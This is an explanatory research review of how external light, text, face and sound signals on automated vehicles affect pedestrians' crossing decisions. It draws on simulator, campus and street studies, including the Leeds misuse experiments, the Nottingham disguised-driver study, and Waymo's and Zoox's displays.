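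The clock started when the rear of the first car had passed. People set off 1.10 seconds sooner on average when the headlights flashed than when they did not, and 0.21 seconds sooner with the band. Each of the three blocks contained 12 signals, and the published times give these gains for each block:

| Signal | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing headlights | 1.43 s | 0.89 s | 0.95 s |
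| Pulsing band | 0.04 s | 0.26 s | 0.27 s |

People needed about 12 encounters before the band had any effect, and the effect stayed small. The headlights worked at once, although the first-block figure overstates their effect. In that block, the headlight group waited 3.3 seconds when the car braked without flashing, compared with 2.6 seconds for the band group when the car was unlit. People who have just seen flashing cars stop may doubt a car that does not flash, much as the Braunschweig participants seemed to doubt a band that stayed steady. By the third block, the headlight group waited only 2.5 seconds without the signal.

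The headlights were also easier to see. In a separate block, people pressed a button as soon as they noticed the signal, which was at 31 m for the headlights and 28 m for the band. At these speeds the car covers the extra 3 m in about 0.3 seconds, but the headlights' advantage was 0.9 seconds, so most of it probably came from knowing what the signal meant. The headlights did not make people feel safer, however. Safety ratings on a four-point scale rose by 0.02 with the headlights and 0.13 with the band, and the two increases did not differ significantly. Faas's participants, by contrast, felt safer but did not set off significantly sooner.

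In Munich, an unexplained pulsing band had a clear effect after only a few encounters, which is hard to reconcile with the slow learning in Leeds. The Munich light came on close to the pedestrian, where it was hard to miss, and the car always stopped, whereas half of the cars in Leeds drove on. Lee and colleagues also caution that a virtual lamp does not emit light as a real one does, so people may notice the signals at different distances on a street.

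### When the light comes on and the car does not stop

If pedestrians step out sooner because they know what a signal means, they could also step out when the signal is wrong. No road trial has tested this with people stepping out, because researchers would have to drive a car at someone who trusted it. The main evidence comes from a CAVE experiment at Leeds, reported in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, which defines misuse as walking into the road without critically evaluating the eHMI's message.

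Sixty people aged 18 to 35 each completed 50 trials. A car came round a corner at 48 km/h and either drove past or began to brake 33 m or 43 m away and stopped 3 m short. The car had a thick white light band on the front and sides, which pulsed in three quarters of the yielding trials and stayed off whenever the car drove past. The researchers had tried the slim cyan band in pilot tests, but people sometimes overlooked it. They explained in the consent form that a lit band meant the car was yielding and that an unlit car might or might not yield. For half of the participants, the band came on one second before the braking, and for the other half one second after.

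In the first 36 trials the light was always correct, and each person saw it 18 times. In trial 37 it came on when the car was 38 m away, but the car kept going. At 48 km/h, the car covered that distance in 2.8 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 m/s needs 3.0 seconds to cross the 4.19 m road, so even someone who started at once could not finish crossing before the car arrived. The same failure happened again in trial 50.

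The researchers excluded seven people who had repeatedly walked in front of cars that were not yielding. For the remaining 53, these are the numbers still in the road as the car passed:

| | Light came on before braking (28 people) | Light came on after braking (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | 10 (36%) | 9 (36%) |
| Second failure | 0 | 5 (20%) |

The same 53 people had each done 12 earlier trials in which the car drove past with its light off. In only four of those 636 trials was the person in the road as the car passed. The car moved the same way in the failure trials, so the light must have accounted for nearly all of the difference.

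The virtual car hit only some of the 36% of participants who were in the road. It was 1.90 m wide, so if it drove down the middle, somebody who had taken a single step would have had about a metre to spare. Some participants were further into the road and were hit, although the paper doesn't give a collision count. The 36% leaves out people who set off and then stepped back when they saw that the car was not slowing, so the share who initially trusted the light was higher.

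The researchers expected more misuse among people used to an early light, who had learned to set off before they could see any braking. The two groups did not differ at the first failure, but the test may have hidden a difference. To treat both groups alike, the researchers switched the light on at 38 m for everyone. The early group was used to seeing it at 46 m or 56 m, so the car seemed closer to them than usual. The late group was used to about 21 m or 31 m, so the car seemed further away than usual, which may have encouraged them to go.

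The first failure clearly raised perceived risk and lowered trust. Average ratings in the two failure trials ranged from 7.8 to 8.9 out of 10 for risk and from 1.6 to 2.4 for trust. Both partly recovered in the very next trials. In the block after the failure, both groups entered the road later than before, and trust fell significantly in the early group. The researchers suggest that people in the early group had learned to use the extra second to check that the car was really slowing. People in the late group could not do this without losing the benefit of the light. This fits the second failure, when nobody in the early group was in the road. However, the researchers want the result replicated, and zero out of 28 is compatible with a true rate of around 10%.

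### A car that slows down for something else

A car that signals and then drives on at full speed has malfunctioned, but in ordinary traffic a misunderstanding is more likely when the car is slowing for another reason, such as a queue ahead. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, a 2024 headset study also done at Leeds, put 30 people in this situation.

Two cars stood at a red light, 34 m beyond the pedestrian. Two more approached at 48 km/h, three seconds apart, and participants could cross between them. As soon as the first had passed, the second, then 40 m away, began to brake. In 24 of every 30 trials it yielded and stopped 3 m short of the pedestrian. In the other six it braked more gently, passed them and joined the queue. Each person completed one block with no signal, one with the pulsing cyan band and one with flashing headlights. Each signal appeared in every trial of its block,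 even when the car did not yield, and nobody explained it to participants.

The two kinds of braking are difficult to tell apart at first. Based on the published decelerations, the yielding car is 18 m away at 31 km/h after two seconds, while the non-yielding car is 16 m away at 37 km/h. The non-yielding car reaches the pedestrian's path 3.8 seconds after it began to brake, still travelling at about 27 km/h. Crossing the 4.2 m road takes three seconds, so pedestrians get across in time if they set off within the first 0.8 seconds but are in danger if they set off a little later.

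The headlights did not change how many people crossed in front of the car that was heading for the queue. The share was 57% with headlights, 54% with the band and 57% with no signal. What changed was when they crossed. The researchers counted crossings that began while the car was between 6 m and 39 m away, after the early opportunity had passed and before the car had almost stopped:

| Car slowing for | No signal | Pulsing band | Flashing headlights |
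|---|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| The queue | 11% | 7% | 17% |

People crossed in this range about twice as often when the car was yielding, so they could partly interpret its movement. The headlights significantly increased these crossings overall, regardless of how the car was braking, but the band did not.

The car hit participants 14 times, 11 of them with the headlights flashing. With 29 people analysed and six such trials each, that is 6% of the risky trials with headlights and 1% of those without. Five people accounted for all 14 collisions, so the rates are weak evidence about the average pedestrian. Thirteen collisions happened in the first two of the three blocks, and nine of the 11 with headlights happened the first or second time the car did not yield in a block.

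People mostly ignored the light band in this study, and it neither helped them nor caused measurable harm. At Leeds in 2022, it had saved a fifth of a second. In the CAVE experiment, a light band was dangerous because the researchers had explained it and made it bright. Manufacturers who want pedestrians to act on a light cannot rely on them not noticing or understanding it to keep them safe when it is wrong.

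### Signals in two lanes

A signal can also mislead pedestrians even when the car showing it does what the signal indicates, because, as Clamann objected, the signal gives no information about traffic in the next lane. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, using two lanes of traffic in virtual reality and tracking participants' eyes.

Forty-five people aged 20 to 28 used a hand controller to steer a virtual character across a two-lane road. AVs drove in each lane at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. In every trial, the cars in only one lane yielded. Each lane's cars displayed nothing, advice to the pedestrian (WALK or STOP) or their own status (BRAKING or DRIVING). All the text was the same colour, so people could not rely on red and green as they apparently had in Delft.

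Displays in only one lane shortened people's average wait, from 11.7 seconds with no displays to 8.9 seconds when only the near cars showed their status and 7.6 seconds when only the near cars gave advice. Displays in both lanes lengthened it to between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds. A display on the far cars also drew people's attention before they had dealt with the near lane. When the near cars showed nothing, people spent 17% of the time they looked at cars on the far ones if those were blank too, 27% if they gave advice and 34% if they showed their status.

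Ye and colleagues then looked for people whom a yielding car had misled about the other lane. They counted someone as misled if they had both looked at the cars that were not yielding and waited for them for less than a minimum time, which the team derived from trials where the yielding cars had no display. The shares were:

| Cars that drove on | Their display | Yielding cars showed BRAKING | Yielding cars showed WALK |
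|---|---|---|---|
| Near lane | None | 11% | 53% |
| Near lane | DRIVING | 7% | 9% |
| Near lane | STOP | 11% | 47% |
| Far lane | None | 16% | 42% |
| Far lane | DRIVING | 29% | 4% |
| Far lane | STOP | 31% | 4% |

WALK misled participants most when the cars that drove on had no display, as would happen on streets where only some cars carry an eHMI. Over half of the participants then paid too little attention to the near lane because a car in the far lane displayed WALK. A status message misled far fewer people in the same situation. It reports only what one car is doing, so pedestrians can more easily see that it does not apply to the other lane. Participants still rated the advice as more useful and satisfying than the status messages.

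The other results were less consistent. A STOP on the near cars barely reduced the harmful effect of a WALK in the far lane, but a STOP on the far cars almost eliminated the harmful effect of a WALK in the near lane. The measure also reflects haste, and a pedestrian can look briefly and still judge correctly. It was nevertheless associated with danger, as being misled by the far lane multiplied the odds of a serious conflict in the near lane by about five. A conflict was serious if the car arrived less than 1.5 seconds after the pedestrian had left its path.

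Ye and colleagues interpret shorter waiting with a single display as a lower mental load, but the same displays also brought the cars closer to pedestrians. With no displays, a near-lane car arrived on average 2.6 seconds after the pedestrian had cleared its path. With displays in only one lane, it arrived after 1.7 to 2.0 seconds. Waiting times alone can't show whether pedestrians waited less because the message was clear or because they had stopped checking.

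Good ratings in a busy scene are weak evidence of safety. In *eHMI for All*, 40 people crossed a two-lane virtual road among other traffic, and also drove and cycled through similar scenes. They felt safer with the light band, trusted the AV more and reported less mental effort, even when bystanders or a crossing cyclist distracted them. But the AV always yielded and the light band was always correct, so pedestrians who trusted it too much would have given the same ratings.

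### Showing the signal only when needed

If a display distracts pedestrians from other traffic, one remedy is to show it less often. Sun and colleagues (December 2025) tested a display controlled by software that estimated, from the speeds and distances of the car and the pedestrian, whether the two agreed on who should go first. They trained the software on 275 encounters filmed by drones at junctions without traffic lights. The car displayed WALK or DON'T WALK only if both seemed to be holding back or both seemed to be going ahead. Thirty-two people wearing headsets were tested with this display, with one that came on whenever the car was within 25 m, and with no display. In each trial, a human-driven car approached from the other direction.

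When the AV yielded, the results were:

| | No display | Fixed at 25 m | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from first looking at the car to crossing | 6.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.8 s |
| Time spent hesitating | 5.6 s | 4.2 s | 3.5 s |
| Time spent looking at the car | 5.8 s | 5.0 s | 4.2 s |
| Attention to surroundings (own rating, 0 to 10) | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |

The selective display came on in all 32 of these yielding trials, no less often than the fixed one, so its advantage must have come from its timing. It appeared once the pedestrian and the car had reached a stand-off, when the pedestrian was probably looking at the car.

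The selective display stayed off in many trials only when the AV did not yield. It came on in 17 of those 32 trials, because in the others the pedestrian had already understood and hung back. People again reported paying less attention to their surroundings with the fixed display (6.0 out of 10) than with the selective one (7.2) or none (7.1). The margin between pedestrians and the human-driven car was also narrower with the fixed display. They would have reached the same spot an average of 2.9 seconds apart, compared with 3.3 seconds with the selective display.

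This supports the idea that a constant signal takes up attention, but the experiment does not address misuse, because each person completed only six scored crossings and the display never gave wrong information. People might even trust a signal that appears only at a stand-off more than a constant one, since they would get used to acting on it when they were least sure about the car. The display still showed WALK while another car was coming the other way.

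### Would people do this on a road?

The rates of misuse in these experiments are probably too high for a real street. Participants in a CAVE cannot be hurt, and the CAVE experiment had no engine sound, which would have revealed that the car was not slowing. The light was larger and brighter than the bands on test cars, and participants had just read that it meant the car was yielding. The researchers expect that untrained pedestrians in traffic might overlook the LEDs. Some differences between simulators and roads would also make people rely more on a light in virtual reality. Feldstein and Dyszak's participants seemed to ignore a car's speed in the headset, and at Alcalá people hesitated longer in front of an unlit virtual car than the real one.

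The simulator comparison between light and no light is harder to dismiss than the rates themselves. Participants were in the road during 36% of first failures, but the same participants had almost never been there when an unlit car drove past. Neither case put them in physical danger, so the lack of danger alone cannot explain the difference.

One piece of evidence from a real vehicle also comes from Braunschweig, where seven participants (16% of the sample, less than half the CAVE's share) set off before the van had begun to brake. The CAVE participants had done the same, but this van then stopped. Because its signal was correct, the figure does not measure misuse. It does show that some people, at least after training, will enter a real lane in response to a light alone.

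In both Leeds experiments with misleading signals, people became more careful after the car had failed to yield. Drivers seem to adapt similarly. The 2024 study cites a comparison in which Malaysian drivers, who are used to unreliable turn indicators, relied more on how other cars moved than British drivers did. But this adaptation requires frequent errors that people survive. If an AV's signal were rarely wrong, almost everyone who met an error would be meeting their first, after hundreds of correct signals rather than 18. The rate for the first failure is therefore more relevant. On a street, the car would hit the pedestrian rather than pass through them, although emergency braking could prevent some of these collisions if the car detected the person in time.

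A partial test on a real road is possible. Participants in Darmstadt stood beside the car's path and pressed a button, so the team could safely have shown them the yielding pulse on a car that drove past. The button presses would have measured how long people went on feeling safe while the light contradicted the speed of a real car approaching in daylight, but not how many of them would have stepped out.

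## A disguised driver on public streets: the Nottingham study

Nearly everyone in the light-band trials had signed up for a study and waited for a researcher's cue to walk. A team at the University of Nottingham in England instead drove on the roads of its campus, which is open to the public, and showed its displays to pedestrians who did not know an experiment was under way. *I, AV* (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023) reported the first results from the video recordings, and *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) added a survey and a fuller analysis.

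### The car and its displays

The car was a Nissan Leaf, driven throughout by a man disguised as a car seat. His costume, inspired by the Stanford one, was made of reinforced cardboard and real seat fabric, and he looked out through a slot covered with see-through black cloth. The BBC's *Driverless cars* identifies him as David R. Large, the lead author. A second researcher sat in full view in the back, to look like a robotaxi passenger, and operated the displays with push buttons. The car carried the research project's logos but was not labelled as self-driving.

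A panel of LEDs on the front of the bonnet and an LED strip along the top of the windscreen made up the eHMI, all in blue-green. The three designs differed in how human they looked:

- A face, which the team calls "high anthropomorphism". Its eyes looked from side to side on the panel. When somebody was waiting to cross, the eyes turned to that side, the face smiled and a speech bubble read "I am giving way".
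- A scanning light ("abstract"), which used only the strip. A spot of light moved from side to side like a single eye, narrowed when a pedestrian was waiting, and blinked to show that the car was giving way. The blinks spelled "I, AV" in Morse code.
- A car icon ("low"), shown on the panel beside the words "giving way". A spot of light on the strip indicated which side the pedestrian was on.

In a fourth condition the car showed nothing. The 2023 paper calls the face "explicit" and the scanning light "implicit". None of the designs told people to cross. Large and colleagues cite the UK's Highway Code, which tells drivers not to wave or flash their lights to invite pedestrians to cross. The researcher in the back switched to the "giving way" display as the car began to brake, so the display gave no earlier warning than the car's movement.

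### The route and the recordings

The car drove a loop with three zebra crossings, where pedestrians have priority, and one unmarked spot where people often cross. The stretch between the lecture theatres and a student building got busy between lectures and at lunchtime. The driver kept to the campus limit of 20 mph (32 km/h), braked gently and gave way to everyone who wanted to cross. He drove only on dry, bright days.

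Cameras in the car recorded about ten hours of video. The team coded the 130 minutes that showed the four crossings, about 32.5 minutes for each condition, and counted 520 pedestrians. Two researchers separately coded a quarter of this footage and agreed on 77% of the codes, not corrected for chance agreement. Four more researchers stood along the route and invited people who had met the car to answer an online survey, and 64 did.

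### What people did

| Display | Pedestrians filmed | Pedestrians per minute | Mean time to walk across (s) | Mean glance time (s) | Made a hand gesture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 276 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 2.9 | 25 (9%) |
| Car icon | 71 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 13 (18%) |
| Scanning light | 74 | 2.3 | Not published | 1.9 | 16 (22%) |
| None | 99 | 3.0 | 7.6 | 1.9 | 9 (9%) |

Only four of the 520 people crossed behind the car, three when it showed the face and one when it showed nothing. In every condition more than 80% kept a steady pace, although some paused in the road to take a photograph. The share who crossed therefore barely differed between displays. A larger difference was unlikely because the car stopped for everyone and people had priority at three of the four crossing points.

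People took significantly longer to walk across in front of the face than in front of the car icon (p = 0.020) or the unlit car (p = 0.004). This is the time spent in the road, whereas the test-track trials measured crossing initiation time. Glances at the car also lasted significantly longer with the face than in each of the other three conditions. The video could not show whether a person was looking at the display or at the empty-looking driver's seat.

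The team explained in their 2023 paper why they did not measure hesitation. A pedestrian already standing at the kerb visibly waits while deciding whether to trust the car, but one walking up to the crossing can decide on the way, so the video shows no delay.

The evidence for a difference between the face and the car icon is weaker than the published p-values indicate. The degrees of freedom in the published tests correspond to 214 crossing times and 283 glance times, not 520 of each. If these measurements were spread across the displays in the same proportions as the pedestrians, the p-value would be about 0.2 for the half-second difference in crossing time and about 0.14 for the difference in glance time. The differences between the face and no display would still be significant.

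A bigger problem is that about four times as many people encountered the face as the car icon in the same amount of footage. Large and colleagues balanced the time each display was on the road because they could not balance the number of people who walked past. They collected the data on three days according to the article, or five according to the 2023 paper. Three days would mean about 11 minutes of coded footage per display per day, so one or two lecture changeovers could account for most of the extra 200 people. People in a crowd tend to walk more slowly and point things out to each other, which would lengthen both crossings and glances whatever the car displayed. The researchers attribute the longer crossings to curiosity about the face, and they may be right. They coded whether each person crossed alone or in a group, so they could check this by comparing only the people who crossed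 alone, but they published no such comparison.

Sixty-three people, 12% of the total, gestured to a car with no visible driver. Forty-seven seemed to be thanking it, nine signalled that they wanted to cross and seven seemed to address a driver directly. Large and colleagues published no significance test for the differences between displays, but a chi-squared test on their counts gives p = 0.007, assuming pedestrians acted independently. Crowding could matter too, since one person may wave for a whole group, but it doesn't explain why so few people gestured at the unlit car, which also met few pedestrians. People may have thanked the car out of habit, and the researchers accept that some may have thought a driver was there.

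### What people said

Of the 64 people who answered the survey, 33 believed that the car was driving itself, 20 were unsure and 11 did not believe it. In *Ghost Busting*, an early summary of the survey, Large, Hallewell and colleagues put the share of believers at over 80%, which is true only if the unsure are included. The Stanford team's costume had convinced a larger share of people. Some of the Nottingham doubters had probably seen through the disguise. On the first day, a group of students walked up to the side of the car and noticed the driver's arms, and two others followed the car to the car park where the team changed the displays.

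Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, only 17 noticed the display before they decided, and ten said it influenced them. All ten had seen the face or the car icon, the two designs that used the panel on the bonnet. These proportions are probably too high for pedestrians in general, because the researchers approached people who had reacted noticeably to the car. In Munich, where participants met the car repeatedly, nearly all had noticed the light bands.

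Of 62 answers about the most important piece of information in people's decisions, 25 were the car's speed, 18 were its distance and 10 were the display. But when the survey asked what a future AV should communicate, 25 of 35 answers were some kind of explicit signal, such as a gesture, a light, a sound or eye contact. As at Duke, many people liked the idea of a signal, though few had used one.

The team also asked people about the display they had seen:

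| | Face (23 people) | Car icon (23 people) | Scanning light (18 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the message clear | 15 | 14 | 3 at most |
| Confident that they had understood it | 15 | 16 | 4 |
| Trusted it | 12 | 16 | 5 |
| Average liking, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The scanning light was rated clearly worse than the other two designs on everything except liking, where the differences were not significant. In the discussion, Large and colleagues say the face had the highest ratings for clarity, confidence and trust. But the car icon was ahead on confidence and trust in their own counts, and the early summary had also ranked it first for clarity. With 23 people in each group, differences this small mean little. The survey collected no ratings for the car without a display, so it cannot show that any of the designs raised trust.

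### What the campus adds and what it costs

The Braunschweig team had recommended studying first encounters, and the Nottingham study comes closer to doing so than any of the light-band trials. Nobody explained the displays to pedestrians, or asked them to watch the car or to cross as soon as they understood the display. The pedestrians were on their way somewhere, and many were walking with friends. More than half of those waiting to cross had made their crossing decision before they noticed the display. A test-track trial is unlikely to reveal this, because its participants have little to look at except the car.

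The researchers had little control over other conditions. They did not record the car's speed, braking or distance, so they could not calculate a space gap or a TTC for any crossing. Braking varied with when pedestrians appeared. The driver was also one of the researchers, which adds to the usual risk that a hidden driver unconsciously brakes differently for some displays. Because the car circled the same roads, some people met it more than once, perhaps with different displays. Survey respondents had to choose the display they had seen most or most recently.

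For practical and privacy reasons, the team also did not link survey answers to the people in the video, so the study can't show whether those who trusted the face were the ones who lingered in front of it. Two thirds of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and younger people are often more open to new technology. The car always gave way, so the study provides no evidence about what happens when a signal is wrong.

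### Deceiving people in traffic

Large and colleagues wrote in 2023 that any on-road trial of an AV in Britain needed a safety driver in the driver's seat. The Nottingham study wanted pedestrians to see no driver, so its driver wore a costume that hid him. He trained in stages, much as the Stanford driver had. During the runs, he and the researcher in the back talked constantly to make sure they had seen everyone on foot.

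An ethics committee in the university's engineering faculty approved the study, including the deception. The team did not ask pedestrians for consent or specifically tell them that they were on camera, reasoning that the campus is open to the public. Researchers along the route wore high-visibility jackets and carried details of the survey. They could describe the study in broad terms to anyone who asked, but were told not to say whether the car was really driverless, because the survey asked about that. The survey included contact details for questions. Large and colleagues describe no debriefing, so a person who waved to the car and walked on may never have learned that it had a driver.

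The disguise also created a safety problem because it made people want a closer look. From the second day, the researchers along the route had the extra job of keeping the most curious people away from the car.

### Do human-like signals help?

The case for human-like signals rests largely on simulations. The University of Tokyo's *Can eyes on self-driving cars reduce accidents?* (2022) reports that people in virtual reality made safer or more efficient crossing choices when a vehicle had robotic eyes that looked at them or away. According to ScienceAlert, 18 people took part. In the Nottingham footage, the face got people's attention, and the researchers saw people smile and laugh at it. They take this, and the waving, as support for human-like designs. But people waved no more often at the face than at the unlit car, and about half as often as at the two less human designs. They also spent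 longer in the road in front of the face, which is no advantage, and whether they set off sooner was not measured. The face and the car icon both had a bright panel and the words "giving way", while the scanning light had neither. Those differences are enough to explain why the scanning light came last, without assuming that looking human helped.

Looking longer at a car does not in itself help pedestrians either. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not all explicit cues help communicate*, tracked the eyes of 61 people watching videos of an approaching car. Roof sensors and text identifying the car as automated drew more and longer looks but did not change how quickly people decided. When a pedestrian symbol lit up as the car braked, people looked less and decided sooner.

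Outdoor tests of eyes on cars have not reproduced a clear gain. In *A Field Study on Pedestrians’ Thoughts toward a Car with Gazing Eyes*, Gui, Toda and colleagues (2023) drove a car with large moving eyes through a public space without explaining them. According to a later paper from the same group, *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026), pedestrians did not regard the eyes as a main reason to trust the car. The later paper also reports a trial in which 20 recruited people crossed in front of a real AV that travelled at up to 20 km/h and showed animated eyes, a red or green light strip, or nothing. The display had no significant effect on when pedestrians stepped out (p = 0.52), but the test pooled the 20 people with 20 simulated pedestrians generated by an AI model, so it is a poor guide to the people alone. Eighteen of the 20 people understood the eyes as a sign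 that the car had noticed them. The other two thought the eyes showed where the car was about to drive, as they did in one of the group's earlier designs.

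## Driverless cars in service: the signals they show and what is known about crossings

Pedestrians in several American cities now meet cars with nobody at the wheel, not imitations like the one in Nottingham, where a man was dressed as a car seat. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, was providing more than 450,000 driverless trips a week by January 2026, according to its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars also show signals to pedestrians, so studying them could in principle answer questions that trials with 20 to 45 people left open. Very little published data shows how those signals affect when people step into the road.

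### Waymo's roof display

Carmona and colleagues note that Google patented a way for AVs to communicate through icons, text and sound in 2012. Axios reported in *AV rollouts advancing, but their signals remain a work in progress* (2018) that Waymo's cars still had no special signals to show their intentions, while Ford was trying a blinking screen above the windscreen.

In 2023 Waymo began using the LEDs in the dome that houses its roof-mounted laser scanner as an eHMI. Maruccia described the first two messages for traffic in *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions*. The other messages in this table come from the 2026 filing.

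| Message | Meaning | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Moving grey and white rectangles | The car is yielding to a pedestrian | When the car has stopped at a stop sign |
| Yellow pedestrian symbol | Somebody is crossing | While the person crosses |
| Boarding icon, on the rear of the dome | The car has stopped to pick up a rider | While the car waits for the rider |
| Exit icon, on all four sides | A rider is getting out | During the exit |
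| Spoken messages from outside speakers | For example, that the car needs more space to move | When staff choose to play one after an interruption |

The yellow symbol is presumably meant for drivers behind, who may not see the pedestrian.

Waymo's yielding signal faces forward and is meant to tell pedestrians that the car has seen them and that it is okay to cross. Ryan Powell, Waymo's head of user experience, said in a May 2025 talk, published as the Institute of Design's *Bonus* (2025), that the signal appears when a pedestrian reaches a stop sign where the car is already waiting. Waymo doesn't use it at traffic lights.

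Waymo chose this situation after asking pedestrians in San Francisco to rate their encounters with its cars. The pedestrians were least sure what a car would do when it had stopped or was stopping. A moving car can show its intention through its path and speed, which Powell calls "legible motion", a term from robotics and animation. When a robot arm reaches for one of two drinks, for example, its goal is clearer if it curves towards the right one early instead of heading between them and swerving at the last moment. Similarly, a Waymo at a four-way stop edges forward to show that it is about to go. A stationary car gives no such cue, so a pedestrian can't tell whether it is waiting for them or about to set off.

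Unlike Waymo, most of the trials used a light to signal from a car that was still moving. The closest comparison is the Munich trial, where people apparently set off only after the car had stopped, and the light shortened their pause before crossing. If Waymo's signal works, it would probably also shorten that pause, which would help traffic but would not lead people to cross sooner in front of a moving car.

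Waiting until the car has stopped also removes much of the danger found in the Leeds CAVE experiment, where people trusted a light on a car travelling at 48 km/h. But the car could still pull away while the signal was on, and other vehicles, which Waymo does not control, might not stop. At a four-way stop, they can come from three other directions. Clamann's objection to "safe to cross" therefore applies to Waymo if pedestrians take the signal as Powell describes it.

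Maruccia's description of the rectangles is closer to a status message, because it concerns only what the car intends to do. Powell acknowledges that people often can't tell whether an external display is an instruction to them or a notice of the car's next move. Waymo tested several designs on the roof of its office, looking for one that was legible, easy to learn and quick to read. Powell says the company has only begun to address the problem.

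The rider's screen covers more situations than the outside signal. When the car yields to somebody on a crosswalk, the screen highlights that crosswalk so the rider can see why the car is not moving. According to Powell, the dome would show the pedestrian nothing if this happened at a traffic light. The lack of a message matters less there because the pedestrian usually has their own signal.

### Zoox's reflectors and sounds

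Zoox, which Amazon owns, began charging passengers in Las Vegas in August 2026, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). Its robotaxi has no steering wheel, looks the same at both ends and can reverse direction without turning round, so a pedestrian needs to know which end is the front before judging what the car will do. Zoox fits reflectors that show this, and Quartz (2026) lists bystanders among the people they are meant for. Engadget's *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car* reports that the latest version has reflectors in a more visible position, with different colours to distinguish front from rear. They show the direction of travel, which people normally read from a car's shape, but not whether the car will yield.

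Zoox's cars also have lights and speakers to communicate with people outside. Axios' *Seeking a common language for self-driving cars* (2021) described sound patterns that the company was developing to direct at individuals. A Zoox employee later told The Robot Report that sound was probably the signal the company used most, because it works equally well by day and night. For example, he said, the car could alert a distracted pedestrian crossing where they shouldn't without honking.

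Zoox's sound is a warning, whereas Waymo's rectangles encourage somebody to go. Sound has the clear advantage that it can reach people who are not looking. More than half of the Nottingham respondents who had been waiting to cross had decided before they noticed the display. But the light-band trials did not test sounds, so they cannot be used to estimate how a Zoox sound changes what people do.

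### What the lighting rules allow

A 2023 review by Wilbrink and colleagues found that SAE's cyan (turquoise) lamp complied with neither the United Nations regulation nor the US federal standard, which specifies white or amber front lights. The question was still open in Europe in February 2026, when the HEIDI partners proposed conditions for allowing displays.

The colours of Waymo's two traffic messages are close to the American white and amber, though that may be a coincidence. The same dome can show other colours, since it displays a waiting rider's initials in a colour the rider picks. Waymo's cars hardly need a cyan lamp to identify them, because the sensors on the roof and front wings already do.

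Zoox's vehicle is a poor guide to the signals an ordinary car may legally show. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) describes it as a demonstration vehicle that is exempt from the applicable federal safety standards. The United States has no federal performance standards for AVs, so developers largely decide when their cars are ready. Waymo told Maruccia's readers that it supports common symbols and sounds for the whole industry. But each company is designing its own, so someone who has learned Waymo's rectangles in San Francisco will not see them on a Zoox in Las Vegas.

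### What people have recorded on the street

The best-known account of crossing in front of these cars is by Geoffrey Fowler, a journalist at *The Washington Post*. According to *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024), Fowler would step onto a marked crosswalk in San Francisco, look at the approaching Waymo and wait to see whether it would stop. He recorded more than a dozen that did not.

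Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks* quotes Waymo's explanation that the car estimates whether a person is about to cross or only standing around, and may not stop if the cars beside it don't yield. Fowler objected that California law requires cars to stop for people in a crosswalk. Phil Koopman, an AV safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed with Fowler and suggested that a Waymo that stopped conspicuously might encourage other drivers to stop too.

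This is the experience of one pedestrian at one crosswalk, and a count of cars that failed to stop gives no rate without the number that did. It still shows a limit of the dome signal, which appears only once the car has stopped. Fowler needed to know whether a moving car was going to yield, and could not tell from the signal's absence because it is also absent on a car that is about to yield. Fowler had to rely on the car's speed, as people did at Duke and Alcalá.

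Waymo's driving has also changed over time. Powell says that its cars were so cautious when they first came to San Francisco that they often waited too long. They met about 30 times as many pedestrians and cyclists there as in Phoenix, and Waymo decided they needed to be somewhat assertive to keep up with traffic. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes the more assertive driving that followed, including one second-hand story of a car that slowed at an intersection without fully stopping. Pedestrians who learned in 2023 that Waymos always wait may therefore have been wrong to expect it by 2025.

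### Driving datasets

Researchers have begun to study pedestrians using recordings that companies have released from their sensor-equipped cars. Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, used the public dataset nuScenes to model how people adjusted their movement when they met a car away from a crossing. Their statistical model combines a conventional model of choice with machine learning.

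Their model included the relative speed of car and pedestrian, the remaining distance, how near a collision was in each direction, and visual looming (the growth in the car's apparent size), which Izquierdo and colleagues also calculated at Alcalá. The results suggest that some of these factors influence movement, and that a risk of collision from the front has the opposite effect to one from behind. The model predicted movement only moderately well. The analysis covers only movement, so it does not show whether people behave differently around an AV than around other cars, or whether a signal matters.

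The label "AV dataset" can also be misleading, because a person may have been driving. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) analyses the University of Sydney's campus recordings, which come from 52 drives between March 2018 and April 2019. The car could drive itself, but a person drove it, at about 7.6 km/h, and stopped only when people blocked the way. Studies of this kind can describe how pedestrians share a path with a slow car, but not how they respond when a computer is driving.

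Research comparing how people respond to automated and human-driven cars is further along for drivers than for pedestrians. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) uses Waymo's Open Motion Dataset to compare the gaps that drivers accept when they pull in front of each kind of car. Pedestrians could be studied in the same way, because the recordings include the human-driven cars around the Waymo. But the dataset cannot show the effect of Waymo's signals to pedestrians, because Waymo first released it in 2021, two years before its cars began to use them.

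### Three effects that look alike

Suppose a camera at a junction showed that people started crossing a second sooner in front of Waymos than in front of other cars. The difference could come from the signal, from the cars stopping earlier and further back than human drivers do, or from people already knowing that Waymos stop.

Carmona and colleagues cite research in which an AV's driving style had a large effect on pedestrians' trust at unmarked crossings but little effect at marked ones. They also note that pedestrians in China prefer to wait until the car has stopped because they mistrust it, so results from California may not apply there.

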